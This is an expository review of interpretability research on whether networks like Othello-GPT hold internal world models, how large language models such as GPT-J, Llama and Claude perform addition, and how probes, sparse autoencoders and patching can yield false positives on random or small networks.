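The synthetic network, which Nanda's team studied, passed almost perfectly, so its board is more than something a probe can extract. The championship network failed badly, although a nonlinear probe could extract its board with an error rate of 9.4%.

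The championship scores probably make that network look worse than it is. It was trained to predict expert moves, and experts avoid many legal moves. It can therefore represent the board correctly and still give a legal but terrible move a probability below 1%, which lowers its distinction recall. The compression test is fairer in this respect, since the same board should get the same predictions. But a board fails that test if any move in any of 30 sampled continuations falls below the 1% threshold, which is much more likely when a network gives many moves a probability close to 1%.

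The team also tested how each network handled detours by sometimes replacing its move with a random legal one and counting how many games it completed without an illegal move.

| Share of moves replaced | Championship network | Synthetic network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 25% | 1% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the championship network fails immediately, but their figures look dramatic because one illegal move spoils a whole game. On real championship games, about 5.2% of the network's predictions were already illegal. If errors are independent, a network with that error rate would complete about 6% of games in which it chose 54 of the 60 moves, close to the 5% observed when a tenth of the moves were replaced. When half the moves are random, the same error rate would give about 20% legal games, but the network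 managed only 1%. Unfamiliar positions therefore make it worse, though it still gets most individual moves right.

The difference between the networks is real. Li and colleagues had already found that probe errors and illegal moves were both much more common in the network trained on championship games. Random games contain many strange positions, so a network can't do well on them by learning typical lines of play. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the style of play.

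Vafa's team found a clearer gap between probes and behaviour in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. In one network trained on random walks through the streets, a linear probe could identify the current intersection 99% of the time, and nearly all the network's next turns were legal. Yet its compression precision was only 0.50, meaning that for half the tested states it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. The map the team reconstructed from its directions included streets with impossible orientations. A very accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour, even if the synthetic Othello network had both.

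### What the network learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network uses its supposed world model when it learns something new. They call their method an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is the kinds of pattern it tends to find when the data leave several possibilities open.

1. Assign 0 or 1 to every board at random.
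2. Fine-tune the network on a small set of games labelled with these numbers.
3. Ask it for the labels of other games.
4. Repeat with many new random assignments, and compare the answers.

There is no correct answer for a board outside the small set. The test measures which games the network treats as alike, using two scores:

respecting the state = how often two games with the same board get the same answer

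distinguishing the state = how often two games with different boards get different answers

A network that always answered 1 would get a perfect first score and zero on the second, so a network must score high on both to show a real bias towards the board. The method also avoids the difficulty over colours, because it depends only on whether two boards are the same, not on how the researcher labels them.

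The team found that the Othello models had only a weak bias towards the board. They tended to group games by their set of legal next moves, so two quite different boards that allowed the same moves often got the same label. Similarly, the team found that a transformer could predict planetary orbits accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data it was applied to.

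This seriously limits what one can do with Othello-GPT's board, and the team report that models with better scores also did better on new tasks that depended on the state. But it doesn't show that the board is missing or unused. Fine-tuning measures which information is easiest to build on, and the network was originally trained to output legal moves, so legal moves should be prominent in its activations, especially near the output.

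*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this preference to training. It separates the gradient into parts and finds that the part that directly improves the next prediction produces the bias towards legal moves. Two other influences help the network represent the full board. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something at one position because later positions will need it. *Circuit sharing* arises because the same weights serve every position. Distinguishing two boards with identical legal moves doesn't help with the next prediction, but it may help several moves later.

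### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defended the hypothesis with a wider range of networks. They trained GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on Othello games, both from scratch and from versions pretrained on language. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. For models trained on all the championship games, error rates ranged from 3.3% to 13.7%. Pretraining on language often made the models worse.

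When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to 2.8–6.2% for synthetic games and 22–37% for championship games. The synthetic result is puzzling because a network with a reliable internal board should be able to make a legal second move. It also seems hard to reconcile with the detour test, in which a network trained on synthetic games completed nearly all its games legally. The way Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves at once may have caused some of the errors.

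Their main evidence is an accuracy of up to 99% in what they call *unsupervised grounding*. This involves comparing two models:

1. Run both models on Othello games and record the activations in their last layers.
2. Train a linear map to convert the first model's activations into the second's, without telling it which activations belong to the same position. A second small network tries to tell converted activations from real ones, and the map learns to fool it.
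3. Refine the map using the pairs that match best.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between the converted activations and the second model's.

A high score means that the two sets of activations have nearly the same shape, apart from a change of coordinates. This is good evidence that different architectures converge on similar representations, as the universality hypothesis predicts. It is weaker evidence that the models represent a board, because the score is calculated without using the board state. Two networks that both grouped games by their legal next moves could also have matching activations. This is a particular concern in the last layer, which the models use to produce the moves. The result is therefore compatible with the bias that Vafa's team found in the same year.

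Yuan and Søgaard also projected the models' representations of moves and report that they reflect the spatial layout of the board. This bears more directly on the claim, but a map of which squares are neighbours does not record which player holds each square at a given moment.

### What counts as a world model

Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its internal activations into a simplified description of the world. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases.

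- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could extract the same description from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could extract it from the output.
- It is *causal* if it determines at least some aspect of what the network does.

The Othello board mostly meets these standards. The ownership of discs counts as learned because it depends on the whole history of captures. It is plausibly emergent too, because many different boards have the same legal moves, and the editing experiments indicate that it is causal. The exception is whether a square is empty, which is a simple function of the input and so isn't learned in this sense.

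The definition allows for approximation. If the conditions hold only roughly, the world model explains only part of the behaviour, and brittle heuristics may explain the rest. The paper gives Othello-GPT as an example. Allowing approximation makes the definition realistic but also rather easy to satisfy. The three researchers who wrote the paper also worked on the original Othello study, so it is unsurprising that the board meets their definition.

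Vafa and colleagues (2024) instead define success by behaviour. A network has recovered the world model if it allows all legal sequences of moves and no others. They prove that this is the same as allowing exactly the legal next moves in every possible position, though a network that is *nearly* perfect on next moves can still be far from recovering the world model. By this standard, a giant table of all legal games would pass. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reject that consequence. A program that looks up every sequence of moves in noughts and crosses would make no mistakes, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

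Neither definition requires the network to have the rules in a general form. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, says that Othello-GPT can learn a hidden model of both the rules and the board. The evidence that it learns the board is much stronger than the evidence that it learns the rules. A network can track the board accurately with hundreds of rules that each apply to a few squares, and none of these rules is the one a person would learn in order to play.

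### What would refute each claim

Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the claim that Othello-GPT has an internal board would fail if a linear probe could read disc ownership as well from the raw moves as from the network's activations, or if editing the internal board left the network's predictions unchanged. Illegal moves would not be enough to refute the claim, because a network can represent the board correctly and still use it badly. In the 2022 experiments, editing the internal board did change the predictions.

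Illegal moves and inconsistent continuations count against the behavioural claim, and the championship network fails by this standard. The critics' doubts could also be refuted, and Vafa and colleagues accept that the synthetic network recovers the true world model. Their later work raises a different doubt, about how networks learn new tasks. High scores for both respecting and distinguishing the board would answer it.

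Finding one mechanism that handles captures all over the board would count against the bag-of-heuristics explanation. *MetaOthello* (2026) may help with the search, since it comes with public copies of networks trained on a single version of Othello and on mixtures of several. A capture mechanism that stayed the same while other rules changed would be hard to describe as a collection of unrelated heuristics. jylin04's team proposed testing their explanation by rebuilding Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they discover, much as Olah's team rebuilt curve detectors. If the rebuilt network made illegal moves that the original avoids, the list of rules would be incomplete.

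## Addition in large language models

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, using weights that also have to handle many other kinds of text. If they add the way small networks do, then the findings from small networks apply beyond toy problems. Three teams have examined how language models do ordinary addition. One describes the method as trigonometry, another as a large collection of narrow rules, and the third as two calculations that run in parallel.

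### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models treat each number from 0 to 99 as a single token.

In GPT-J, the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 lie roughly along a line, but they also have patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The pair proposed this description:

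activation for a = weighted sum of a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Here four circles share one line. Each circle takes two terms and the line takes one, so nine terms approximate an activation with 4,096 dimensions.

They tested the description by patching, replacing the activation for one number with either another number's real activation or the helix's version of it. The real activation raised the logit of the new answer by 8.34 on average, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09, and nine directions chosen by principal component analysis, which finds where the data vary most, raised it by 6.13. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting the helix, it no longer had a relevant effect, so the formula is not flexible enough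 to fit arbitrary data.

They then proposed that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

The circles help to explain the model's mistakes. Suppose the later layers scored each candidate answer with a cosine on every circle, as the modular addition networks do. (GPT-J's real outputs are messier.) If the right answer is 95, the scores are:

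| Period | 95 | 94 | 85 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.309 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.809 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 1.12 | 3.81 | 4 |

The circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, so the model needs the line to tell them apart. Among numbers near the correct answer, the strongest competitors are 10 away. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that a failure to carry doesn't explain them.

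GPT-J keeps much of its behaviour when only the proposed parts remain. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of its 28 MLP layers had 95% of the effect of patching all 28. About 1% of the neurons were enough for 80% of the prompts. The model kept roughly 75% of that performance when the inputs to those neurons were replaced with fitted lines and waves.

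The main gap is step 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure a Clock and suspect that the MLP layers use the angle-sum identities, but they could not isolate that computation. Averaging two points and doubling the angle, as the Pizza algorithm does, would also produce a point at the angle of the sum. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama, the most accurate of the three models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm.

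### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concentrated on Llama3-8B but also studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama3. They covered all four arithmetic operations and used only problems that the model answered correctly.

Patching identified a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers produce the answer. When everything outside the circuit was replaced by average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. In the middle and late layers, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough for high performance.

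The team plotted how strongly each of these neurons activated for every pair of numbers. Many plots had patterns a person could name. One neuron activates for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and others activate when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. The team call this a "bag of heuristics", which is also how jylin04's team explained Othello-GPT.

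To test the idea, the researchers sorted the neurons by the type of rule they followed. A neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap between the problems that activated it most and the problems the rule covers was above 0.6. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% followed at least one rule. Ablating all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems covered by that rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less.

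The ablations are good evidence that the neurons matter for the problems that match their labels. The evidence for the labels is weaker, because the team drew up the list of rules after looking at the plots, and a threshold of 0.6 allows many exceptions. They acknowledge that their categories reflect what people find easy to recognise.

The rules also don't explain the model's errors very well. The team thought a model might fail when too few rules applied, but the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

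### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a *replacement model* to imitate Claude's MLP layers with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to label than neurons. For a given prompt, they traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping those features in Claude itself.

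For 36 + 59, they found one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that computes its last digit.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Second number | Near 57 | Ends in 9 |
| Both numbers | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The rough path narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 87 to 96, and the other path gives the last digit, 5. Only 95 fits both, so the rough path has to be right only to within about five. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens, because the rough path already puts the sum in or near the nineties.

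The last-digit path depends on a "lookup table feature", which in effect stores one entry of the addition table (6 + 9 ends in 5). When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. We would expect this if the paths are separate. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, when the same logic would predict 92 (6 + 6 ends in 2), so the paths don't explain everything about the last digit.

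The lookup table feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is strong evidence that Claude reuses this small piece of arithmetic in different settings.

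Lindsey and colleagues don't quantify how much of Claude's addition the two paths explain. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model also takes Claude's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the attention heads move these particular pieces of information.

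### The model's own explanation

The team then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The team traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Claude had combined a 6 and a 9, as it said, but the team found no sign that it had carried the 1.

Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying is weak evidence about the mechanism, even though it sounds convincing. Most people learned to add this way, so Claude's training text presumably contains many explanations of the method, and a model that had learned to imitate them would give the same answer whatever its circuits did. Lindsey and colleagues similarly note that a model learns to explain addition through one process and to do it through another.

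Claude's explanation would have been more informative if it had instead described a rough total near 92 and a separate last digit, because this is a much less common way to explain a sum. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible but may be unrelated to the underlying computation, and examines whether training can fix this.

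### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how activations represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe when individual neurons respond. A neuron that takes its input from the circle of period 2 and activates on one side of it will look like a rule for even numbers. If it takes its input from the circle of period 10, it will look like a rule about last digits, and if it uses the line or the largest circle, it will look like a rule about a range. Claude's two paths are also consistent with this explanation, since the short periods give the last digit and the long ones give the rough size.

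*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* cites both studies as evidence that language models represent numbers on several circles, but this plays down a difference between them. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and some of their rules are awkward to express as waves. For instance, describing a neuron that activates only when the two numbers are equal would take a great many waves.

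The two accounts conflict over whether the model computes the sum as an intermediate step. In the helix account, some layers build a representation of a + b and later layers read it. In the other account, many independent neurons each promote certain answers, and the model's answer comes only from their combined effect. For GPT-J, which both teams studied, the patching results favour an intermediate sum. At some layers, the helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the activations at the last position better than 27 principal components did. The neuron ablations are consistent with an intermediate sum, because removing the neurons that build or read a helix would also make the answers less accurate.

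Nikankin and colleagues also contrast the models' imperfect accuracy with the robustness of a true algorithm. This is not a strong argument, since a model that carries out a general procedure with noisy components can still make mistakes.

### How far earlier work suggested the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark say they took the Clock algorithm from Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition. Zhou and colleagues had already found periodic features in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people count in tens. Their first evidence for the period of 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but disappeared with 361.

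They were therefore looking for circles, but their later tests did not assume that circles mattered. When they patched in the helix, it could have done no better than the polynomial. They found a use for the period of 2 in the same way. The only part of the earlier work they adopted without a comparable test was the name Clock, which suggests how the model combines two helices.

We might also expect a model to represent numbers on circles when the addition isn't modular, because circles can separate numbers that are close together on a line. In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, with an R² of 0.997, and tried to add by adding positions along it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A small error on the line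 is enough to confuse 95 with 94, but those numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

Periodic patterns are fairly easy to find. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and in much older methods that assign vectors to words. The same periods even appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no network involved.

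They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same data. The LSTM had a stronger period-10 component than the transformer, but a linear probe couldn't recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings any better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for the transformer. A Fourier plot alone is therefore poor evidence that a model can use the pattern. The patching results for the helix don't have this weakness.

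The periods are also less surprising than the key frequencies of the modular addition networks, which varied with the starting weights. People write numbers in base 10, and the prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5. A model trained on human text could easily learn these periods from the way people use numbers.

### Studies from 2026

Two studies of Llama models provide evidence that they use general machinery for addition, although the studies describe it differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B works with hours, days and months. To find the month eight months after August, for example, Llama adds 8 and 8 in base 10, using periodic features, and then converts 16 to 4, for April. The study isolated 28 neurons that write to these features. The small modular networks would instead add directly on a circle of 12. Someone extrapolating from those networks would have expected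 Llama to do the same, so the base-10 finding is unlikely to reflect expectations from the earlier work.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, started from the account based on narrow rules. In three Llama models, they found a core of neurons that each model uses for symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

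That is strong evidence of reuse, but it doesn't favour rules over a helix. The team classified the neurons with the method of Nikankin and colleagues, so the resemblance to the earlier rules comes partly from the method. They also copied activations from the layers where a probe can already read the answer, so the transfer may have supplied the answer itself, whatever mechanism produced it.

The helix description fits a newer model, Gemma4-12B, less well. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found 22 directions in the model's activations, near the end of the network, that control its answers to additions and subtractions. Swapping the activations along these directions between two problems swapped the answers in 69–86% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was text or an image. Swapping along just the 11 directions that best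 matched periodic waves produced 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. The Llama result strengthens the case for periodic features in the model where Kantamneni and Tegmark had their weakest results, but the Gemma result suggests that their description doesn't extend to every model.

One possible reason is that Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark had warned that an earlier Gemma model, which also splits numbers into digits, must need extra steps. Yet Gemma 4 seems to work out the whole number first. Suppose its answer is 52, and the researchers swap in 57 along 13 directions that don't affect the digit it is about to write. The model still writes 5, but then tends to write 7 instead of 2. In such tests, the next digit matched the swapped-in number 77.6% of the time. This is evidence that the model represents the sum internally, as in the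 helix account, but not that the representation is shaped like a helix.

Longer sums seem to involve something closer to the schoolbook method. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds even in models that treat a three-digit number as one token. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. It writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to estimate each carry before it has written the digits that the carry comes from. They propose that the model keeps track of a continuous quantity:

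carry potential = (sum of the next column to the right)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

The carry is the carry potential rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the potential is close to a whole number, a little noise can push it past that number and make the digit wrong by one. The model's errors were concentrated in these cases.

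For 36 + 59, the formula gives a carry potential of 1.5 and a tens digit of 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, much as in Claude's explanation. But Qwen appears to estimate the carry from the size of everything to the right, instead of passing a 1 from column to column.

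## What the methods report when there is nothing to find

Most of the evidence that language models add with waves or narrow rules, and that they contain induction heads and internal game boards, comes from probes, patching and ablation. The strength of this evidence depends on how often these methods give false positives. One way to estimate that rate is to run the methods on networks that have learned nothing.

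In the best-known experiment of this sort, a 2009 neuroscience study, Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many small regions separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

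*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. It cites several methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks, including feature attribution, which highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that the highlights could still look sensible after they randomised a network's weights. Correcting for the number of tests would have fixed the salmon study, but it doesn't fix the harder cases in AI, where the effects are large compared with chance and look small only when compared with the results from a random network.

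### Probes on untrained networks

Different words still produce different activations in a random network, so a probe can learn that the activations produced by "awful" tend to go with bad film reviews, even though the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking probes with *control tasks*. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it does nearly as well on these labels as on parts of speech, its success with parts of speech is weak evidence about the network. They found that popular probes often failed this check.

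Another check is to train the same probe on many random copies of the network. The paper on dead salmons turns this into a significance test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper first applied the test to BERT, a language model from 2018, using probes for whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. Among probes for parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks.

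Much of this information is available from the words alone and survives a pass through random layers, so a probe can find it in BERT but can't show that training put it there. The test can also detect an effect of training, as it did in Pythia-160M. Probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the model's embeddings alone, with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while trained layers slightly improved it, and the difference was highly significant by the final layers. The trained layers had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

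Some properties are easier to recover from a random network than others. Individual words convey sentiment, but a single Othello move doesn't show who will own a square ten moves later, so the untrained network was a more reassuring control for Othello.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need a concept to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to find the concepts itself, by rewriting each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

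x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, and for any given input most of the z values are zero. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature the network uses. Because there are thousands of directions, they usually have a language model describe the text that activates each one, then score the description by whether a language model can use it to predict where the direction is active.

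Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while in smaller models the gap was wider. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

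The descriptions of the random networks could still be accurate, since many directions responded to only one or a few tokens, and such directions are easy to describe. But an accurate description doesn't show that the network learned the feature. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the usual score misses, by measuring how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but not in later layers of random networks.

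Other experiments have distinguished trained networks from random ones more easily. Heap and colleagues mention two, one on transformers with a single layer and one on networks trained on chess. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are already sparse, meaning that any given concept is absent from most text.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

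The team then tested autoencoders on real language models, with part of each autoencoder frozen at random values or restricted to stay near them. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. The close scores are slightly weaker evidence against the trained autoencoders because the rest of each restricted autoencoder still learned. The version that came closest to full training on reconstruction also let each direction turn by up to 37° from its random starting point, which is a lot of freedom in 2,304 dimensions.

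A high score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a feature. The labels on the related sparse features in the account of addition in Claude are also weak evidence. The experiments that suppressed or swapped those features support that account better than the labels do.

### Patching an unused pathway

Experiments that change a network's behaviour are harder to fool, but they can still mislead when a researcher patches only part of an activation. To patch along one direction v (a vector of length 1), the researcher computes

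patched activation = activation + (amount of v in the other run − amount of v in this run) × v

A made-up activation with two coordinates shows how this can go wrong. The first coordinate is +1 when a sentence's subject is singular and −1 when it is plural, but no later layer uses that coordinate. Later layers do use the second coordinate, but it is always 0 on ordinary text. The network must therefore get the subject's number from somewhere else.

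Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71), from a singular sentence with activation (1, 0) into a plural one with activation (−1, 0). The activations' components along v are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 × v, or (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the output changes, and the diagonal seems to encode whether the subject is singular or plural. Patching the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

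*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) described this illusion and reported it in a language model. The model was performing *indirect object identification*, in which it reads that John and Mary went to a shop and that John gave something to someone, and has to supply "Mary". A team led by Zhengxuan Wu, whose method searches for directions to patch, replied in part that the directions still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good answer if the aim is control, but it doesn't help identify which algorithm the network uses, because the diagonal in the example controls the output too.

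The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, because the search can select any mixture that produces that effect. A probe is less likely to include a coordinate that never varies in the data. The Othello edits used directions from probes, so the risk is lower for them.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

A circuit that a researcher finds may also be only one of several that work. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to test every possible circuit in them. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

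An even simpler network, made up for illustration, shows why there can be several answers. It has four neurons:

| Inputs a, b | Neuron 1: a + b | Neuron 2: ReLU(a + b − 1) | Neuron 3: ReLU(a − b) | Neuron 4: ReLU(b − a) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

output = ½ × (neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2) + ½ × (neuron 3 + neuron 4)

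The answer counts as 1 if the output is above 0.25. With only neurons 1 and 2, the four outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so every answer is right. Someone who found this circuit would say that the network computes "a or b, but not both". With only neurons 3 and 4, the outputs are the same, but the natural description is "a without b, or b without a". Each circuit has two neurons, so we can't choose between them by size.

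Single neurons can also be ambiguous. Neuron 1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. If everything above 0 counts as "on", it is an OR gate, and if only 2 counts as "on", it is an AND gate.

Méloux and colleagues studied an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly and, on average, about 536 consistent ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

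They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could implement it. For this they used a stricter causal test. They set one variable of the algorithm to its value on a different input, set the corresponding neurons to their values on that same input, and checked that the algorithm and the network still gave the same answer. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 placements that passed every time, including some for each algorithm.

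As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts seem to overstate the problem for most published matches. They include cases where the same algorithm fits different sets of neurons. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, compared with 12,769 for addition modulo 113, so a wrong reading has few chances to fail. The team did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, but that task, like XOR, has only two possible answers. The experiments do show that a perfect score on the usual criteria doesn't guarantee that a reading is the only one that fits.

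### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The causal test depends on a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. This is because a flexible enough map can do the computation itself. As long as an activation still identifies the input, the map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it and return the value of any variable the researcher wants.

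This is the old worry about powerful probes, applied to causal methods. Most researchers avoid it by allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. The linear restriction is therefore a reasonable bet for language models, but it is still an assumption about how networks store information. Without it, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be.

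### Different circuits, same mechanism

Circuits with different parts are not necessarily evidence of different algorithms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy the next token of a repeated random sequence, which is what induction heads do. To extract each circuit, an automated method tested the connections between attention heads and MLP layers one at a time and removed those that made little difference to the output.

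The team ran the extraction separately on common and rare words, three times for each frequency band. The circuits were less specialised by word frequency than they looked. When the team added the connections unique to one band to the core that all bands shared, accuracy on the other bands improved almost as much as on the band itself (97% as much in the largest model). Repeated extractions on the same band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' data as on its own.

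For all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control) recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The connections common to all five conditions came disproportionately from previous-token heads and, in the three largest models, from induction heads too. This supports the induction account, because the mechanism was stable even though the lists of connections varied. That variation also makes it harder to tell from a single extraction which connections matter.

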